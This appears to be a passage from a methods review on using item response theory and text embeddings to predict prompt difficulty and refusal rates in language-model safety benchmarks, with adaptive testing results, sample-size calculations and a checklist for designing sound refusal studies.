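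An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that similar texts get similar lists. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to predict the difficulty of test questions. Its data covered 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, most of which test knowledge or reasoning. One of the datasets is AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark, for which the data covered 5,236 prompts and 41 language models.

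For each question, they took 4,096 numbers from Llama-3-8B and predicted difficulty as a weighted sum of them. They estimated the weights and the distribution of θ together, directly from the responses. This is a linear logistic test model with 4,096 columns in its design matrix, though the meaning of each column is unknown. They fitted one set of weights per dataset and another for all the datasets together, with a short description of the dataset placed before each question.

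The predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated question by question, including on held-out questions. This held across the datasets, and embeddings from a second language model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results. For comparison, the ordinary Rasch model had an average AUC of 0.83 on randomly hidden responses. (AUC is the same measure as AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing.)

This is the best evidence so far that difficulty can be predicted from a prompt's text, and it includes a safety benchmark. But Truong and colleagues measured success by AUC and by how well the estimated abilities matched full-benchmark scores, not by the error in b. AUC depends only on how the responses are ranked. For any one language model, predicted difficulties half as spread out as the true ones would give the same AUC, so AUC can be good even when the errors in logits are large.

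The baseline also matters. In another of their experiments, the Rasch model predicted a language model's answers to 50 further questions with an AUC of 0.78, while the language model's average score on an earlier 50 questions gave an AUC of 0.5. That baseline could not have done better within one language model, because it assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer. The comparison therefore shows that knowing the questions' difficulties helps, but not how much the Rasch model improves on a sensible alternative.

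The second application was a program that writes new questions at a chosen difficulty. Requested and achieved difficulty differed by 0.15 on average on test data, but the "achieved" difficulty was itself a prediction from the same formula. A better check used responses from 35 language models to generated AIR-Bench prompts. For the eight models left out of calibration, positions (θ) on the original and generated prompts correlated at about 0.81. With only eight models, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.25 to 0.96, and the check tests θ rather than the difficulty of particular prompts.

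### Coded features or embeddings?

An embedding contains far more information than four coded features, but its main weakness is that a formula using it can easily overfit. With 4,096 free weights, the formula could reproduce the difficulties of all 398 prompts in the HarmBench audit exactly, even if the embedding's columns were meaningless. Penalizing large weights reduces overfitting, but only testing on held-out prompts can show whether it does so enough.

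Overfitting of this kind occurred in language testing. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) predicted the difficulty and discrimination of vocabulary questions from a Duolingo practice test, holding out 20% of the questions. In one task, which had 585 questions with 1,000 sampled responses each, people completed a partly hidden word in a passage. Fifteen simple features, such as the word's length and its frequency in English, predicted responses to held-out questions better than the same features plus embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

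Sharpnack and Lo attribute this to overfitting and expect that a larger bank of questions could change the result. That would fit Truong and colleagues' findings, since most of their datasets had thousands of questions. The vocabulary task already had plenty of responses but too few questions. A refusal study with a few hundred prompts has the same shortage, so coded features are the safer choice.

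The length and frequency of a word come straight from the text, but someone has to judge the severity of a request. In its review of earlier work, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), a study of exam questions, describes hand-built features as laborious to extract and possibly poor at transferring between domains. A compromise is to have a language model make the judgments. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) does this for mathematics questions by having the model assess each one as an experienced teacher might, and compares the resulting features with linguistic measures and embeddings.

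Embeddings can also give misleading uncertainties. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (Mehrabi, 2026) used them to predict which personality traits each of 50 questionnaire items measures. In simulated tests of 200 people, scores based on the embeddings correlated with the true traits at 0.825, close to the 0.857 for parameters estimated from real responses, but the reported variance was almost four times as large. The items were all short statements in everyday language, so their embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the trait, and the method could barely tell the traits apart.

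Reported variance can also be low when scores are inaccurate. Mehrabi also tried a measure of word overlap, whose reported variance was as low as that of the properly estimated parameters, although its scores were the least accurate of the three. The same problem could arise in predicting refusal when prompts share alarming words but differ in actual harm. An analyst should check whether about 70% of the held-out responses with a 70% predicted chance of refusal are refusals.

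An embedding may predict a prompt's difficulty better than the feature weights do, but it doesn't show whether severity, a role-play or the style of the benchmark accounts for that difficulty. It is still useful for checking a codebook. If adding the embedding to the coded features greatly reduces the error on held-out prompts, the codebook omits something relevant in the text.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for refusals, or to have held out whole prompts and predicted their refusal from severity, explicit wording, role-play and domain together.

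### Adaptive safety testing

Known difficulties make it possible to measure a language model with far fewer prompts. An adaptive test starts from an average θ, selects the prompt that would be most informative at that value, updates θ after the response and repeats. In the two-parameter model, the information in one response is

a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of a refusal. With a = 1, it peaks at 0.25, when the chance is one half. In the earlier worked example, a language model at θ = 0.5 has a 62% chance of refusing prompt 4 and a 92% chance of refusing prompt 6. The information is 0.24 for prompt 4 and 0.08 for prompt 6, so prompt 4 reveals about three times as much about this model.

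Spagliardi and colleagues tested the method on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set ten models aside and estimated the item parameters from the rest. They then measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those ten. The table shows the shortest test length at which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation that randomly chosen prompts achieved at the same length.

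| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive test length | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

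The reduction from 5,694 prompts to six did not extend to every benchmark. Random selection did slightly better than the adaptive method on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that adaptive selection helps mainly on very short tests. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

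These savings also exclude the responses needed to estimate the difficulties. For AIR-Bench, 72 language models responded to all 5,694 prompts, giving about 410,000 responses. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse many times, and advise against it for a single evaluation. They also warn that the item parameters describe the prompts only relative to the language models that supplied the responses.

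Predicted difficulties could help when there are no responses from which to estimate prompts' difficulties, for example when developers have trained on a benchmark's prompts and an evaluator has to write new ones. How much they would help depends on the residual item variance, which is the variance in difficulty that the features don't explain. Suppose that prompts' difficulties have a variance of 3.0, the Rasch model holds, and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.5 for a language model whose strictness is two logits above the average prompt's difficulty. The evaluator would need 16 responses if every prompt's difficulty were known exactly and matched the model's strictness, about 29 if prompts were matched using features that explain 40% of the variance, and about 49 if prompts were random and their difficulties unknown.

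Testing a new prompt on a few language models may be an easier way to find its difficulty, b, than predicting it from features. One response from a language model with a known θ typically carries about 0.2 units of information about b, while a prediction from features carries 1 divided by the residual item variance. The second column below is 1 divided by the first column, then divided by 0.2, which gives the number of responses that carry as much information as the prediction.

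| Residual item variance | Language models whose responses would be equally informative |
|---|---|
| 1.8 (features explain 40%) | 3 |
| 0.6 (80%) | 8 |
| 0.15 (95%) | 33 |

Features that explain 40% of the variance are therefore about as informative as answers from three language models. Using features saves real effort when an expert has to judge each answer, or when the evaluator has thousands of candidate prompts to sort. With a few hundred prompts and an automatic judge, collecting the answers makes more sense.

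### More prompts or more ratings?

Ford and colleagues' data show that a large number of ratings can add little. Their role-play weight, averaged over English and Spanish, was 0.77 with an interval from 0.02 to 1.40, which implies a standard error of (1.40 − 0.02)/3.92, or 0.35.

A calculation that ignores the ratings altogether gives nearly the same number. (It is not in the paper, but it uses the published figures.) The regression compares 127 role-play prompts with 33 noise prompts, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.74, so the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is

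1.74 × √(1/127 + 1/33) = 0.34

All other sources of error, including the limited number of ratings, account for the difference between 0.34 and 0.35, so collecting ten times the 52,272 ratings would barely have changed the interval.

More role-play prompts would not have helped much either, because the 33 noise prompts contribute about four-fifths of the variance. Even with unlimited role-play prompts, the standard error would still be 0.30. Dividing the same 160 prompts equally between the two strategies would have given a standard error of 0.28.

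Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a weight η at the usual 5% level, each of two equal groups needs about

2 × residual item variance × (2.8 / η)²

prompts. The table applies this to residual variances from three studies described earlier.

| Source of the residual variance | Variance | Prompts per group, η = 0.5 | Prompts per group, η = 1.0 |
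|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, adversarial prompts | 3.03 | 190 | 48 |
| Weidener and colleagues, protein design | 0.85 | 54 | 14 |
| Survey on verbal aggression | 0.16 | 10 | 3 |

These are minimums, because they assume unlimited responses and language models that all react alike. The rows differ because some sets of prompts are more uniform than others. The protein-design prompts share a template, while the red-teamers each wrote their own scenarios. Weights can be estimated more precisely from uniform prompts, but the conclusions apply to a narrower class of requests.

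A prompt effect that looks small still matters for the standard errors. In one analysis, Weidener and colleagues attribute only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes to the prompt, and conclude that an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors clustered by prompt is enough. Each prompt received about 95 responses, from 19 language models with five tries each. For a feature of the prompts, such as severity, the correlation among responses to the same prompt multiplies the variance of an average by about 1 + 94 × 0.022, or 3.1. Treating the responses as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.75.

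Clustering by prompt corrects for this, but not for the small number of language models behind the regression's main result, on whether Anthropic's models refuse more. The mixed-effects version described earlier is better for judging that result.

The same analysis gives a between-prompt variance of 0.41, about half of the 0.85 from the mixed-effects version. Most of the gap could come from the shrinkage described earlier, since leaving out the differences between language models would reduce 0.85 to about 0.44. Anyone using a published residual variance to plan a study should therefore check which random effects the regression included.

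### Few language models and many prompts

Evaluations of language models usually have far more questions than test takers, the reverse of most exams. OpenEval, a public archive of responses to individual benchmark items, has between 11 and 252 language models per dataset.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four estimation methods recover known item parameters and abilities from simulated responses. The simulations used three common item response models, with realistic item parameters and ability distributions taken from six benchmarks. Two of the estimation methods were established (marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo), and two were designed for large datasets (variational inference and a neural network). Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the established methods could become too slow to run on large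 benchmarks. The methods designed for large datasets could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

Jiang and colleagues simulated capability benchmarks, but refusal data have both problems. The slower methods are still feasible for a typical refusal study with a few hundred prompts, so there is little reason to risk the faster ones.

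The errors can be large in real data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models in half, fitted the two-parameter model to each half and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first. In the second half, these prompts kept only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Many had high estimates by luck, since a prompt that happens to separate a small sample perfectly has no finite discrimination estimate. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

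Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. Bulut's simulation recovered difficulty well with 15 language models in six scaffolds. With far more data, the estimates become almost perfectly repeatable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 open models into two random groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions in each group. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

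In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of language models, so halving it takes four times as many. The error in each language model's position fell in the same way with the number of items. Adding 50 language models with known answer probabilities to 100 with binary answers improved the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with binary answers, although the simulation assumed that the probabilities were less noisy.

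A small sample of language models affects estimates of feature weights less than estimates of single difficulties, because errors in the difficulties (b) average out over prompts. With 30 language models and about 0.2 units of information per response, a Rasch difficulty has a standard error of about 0.41, or a variance of 0.17. Adding this variance to a residual item variance of 1.8 increases the standard error of a feature weight by less than 5%. With ten language models, the increase is about 13%. The bigger problem with a small sample is that the weights themselves differ between language models.

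### Relatives count for less

A study usually has less independent evidence than its number of language models suggests, because many of the models are versions of one another, or share training data and a developer's refusal policy. Takayama and Shimizu analyzed 6,544 entries on public leaderboards and found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with a different average score from other models of the same estimated ability. They note that their standard errors assume the models are independent, and that related models violate this assumption.

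The effective number of language models can be calculated with the formula that survey researchers use for clusters. If n language models come in families of m, and the deviations of two relatives from the average weight correlate at ρ, the sample is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Thirty language models from five developers, six from each, with ρ = 0.5, are worth 30/3.5, or about nine. If the role-play weight has a standard deviation of 0.6 between models, its standard error is then at least 0.20, instead of the 0.11 for 30 unrelated models. Adding more releases from the same five developers could never bring it below 0.19.

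Random splits don't reveal this problem. The two groups of 500 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* both drew on families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so the correlation of 0.992 shows that the difficulties are stable within that population. Testing whether they also hold for a new developer's models requires leaving out one developer at a time.

### A checklist for a sound study

- **Prompts.** Cross the features or write matched pairs, keep the groups equal in size, and choose the number of prompts from a realistic residual variance. For varied adversarial prompts, this means about 50 per group for a weight of one logit and 190 for half a logit.
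- **Language models.** Recruit as many developers as possible before adding more versions from each, and report both counts.
- **Coding and scoring.** Fix the codebook and the cut-off for a refusal in advance. Have people check a sample of both for every feature, and repeat the analysis with a second judge.
- **Model.** Include a residual for each prompt and a random weight for each feature of interest. Group related prompts and related language models with random effects of their own. With few developers, put priors on the variances.
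- **Simulation.** Before collecting data, simulate responses with the planned numbers of prompts, models and developers, and check that the software recovers the weights.
- **Test on new prompts.** Hold out whole prompts together with their paraphrases, then a whole benchmark, then a whole developer. Compare the log-loss with a constant difficulty, an embedding and difficulties estimated from responses.
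- **Results.** Give each weight with its interval, its standard deviation between language models and the residual item variance, and state what a 1 means.
- **Data.** Publish every response with the prompt, its codes, the judge's label, the settings and the date. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which introduced OpenEval, argues for making this standard practice. Where a prompt is too dangerous to publish, its codes and the refusals it drew are still enough for others to refit the model.
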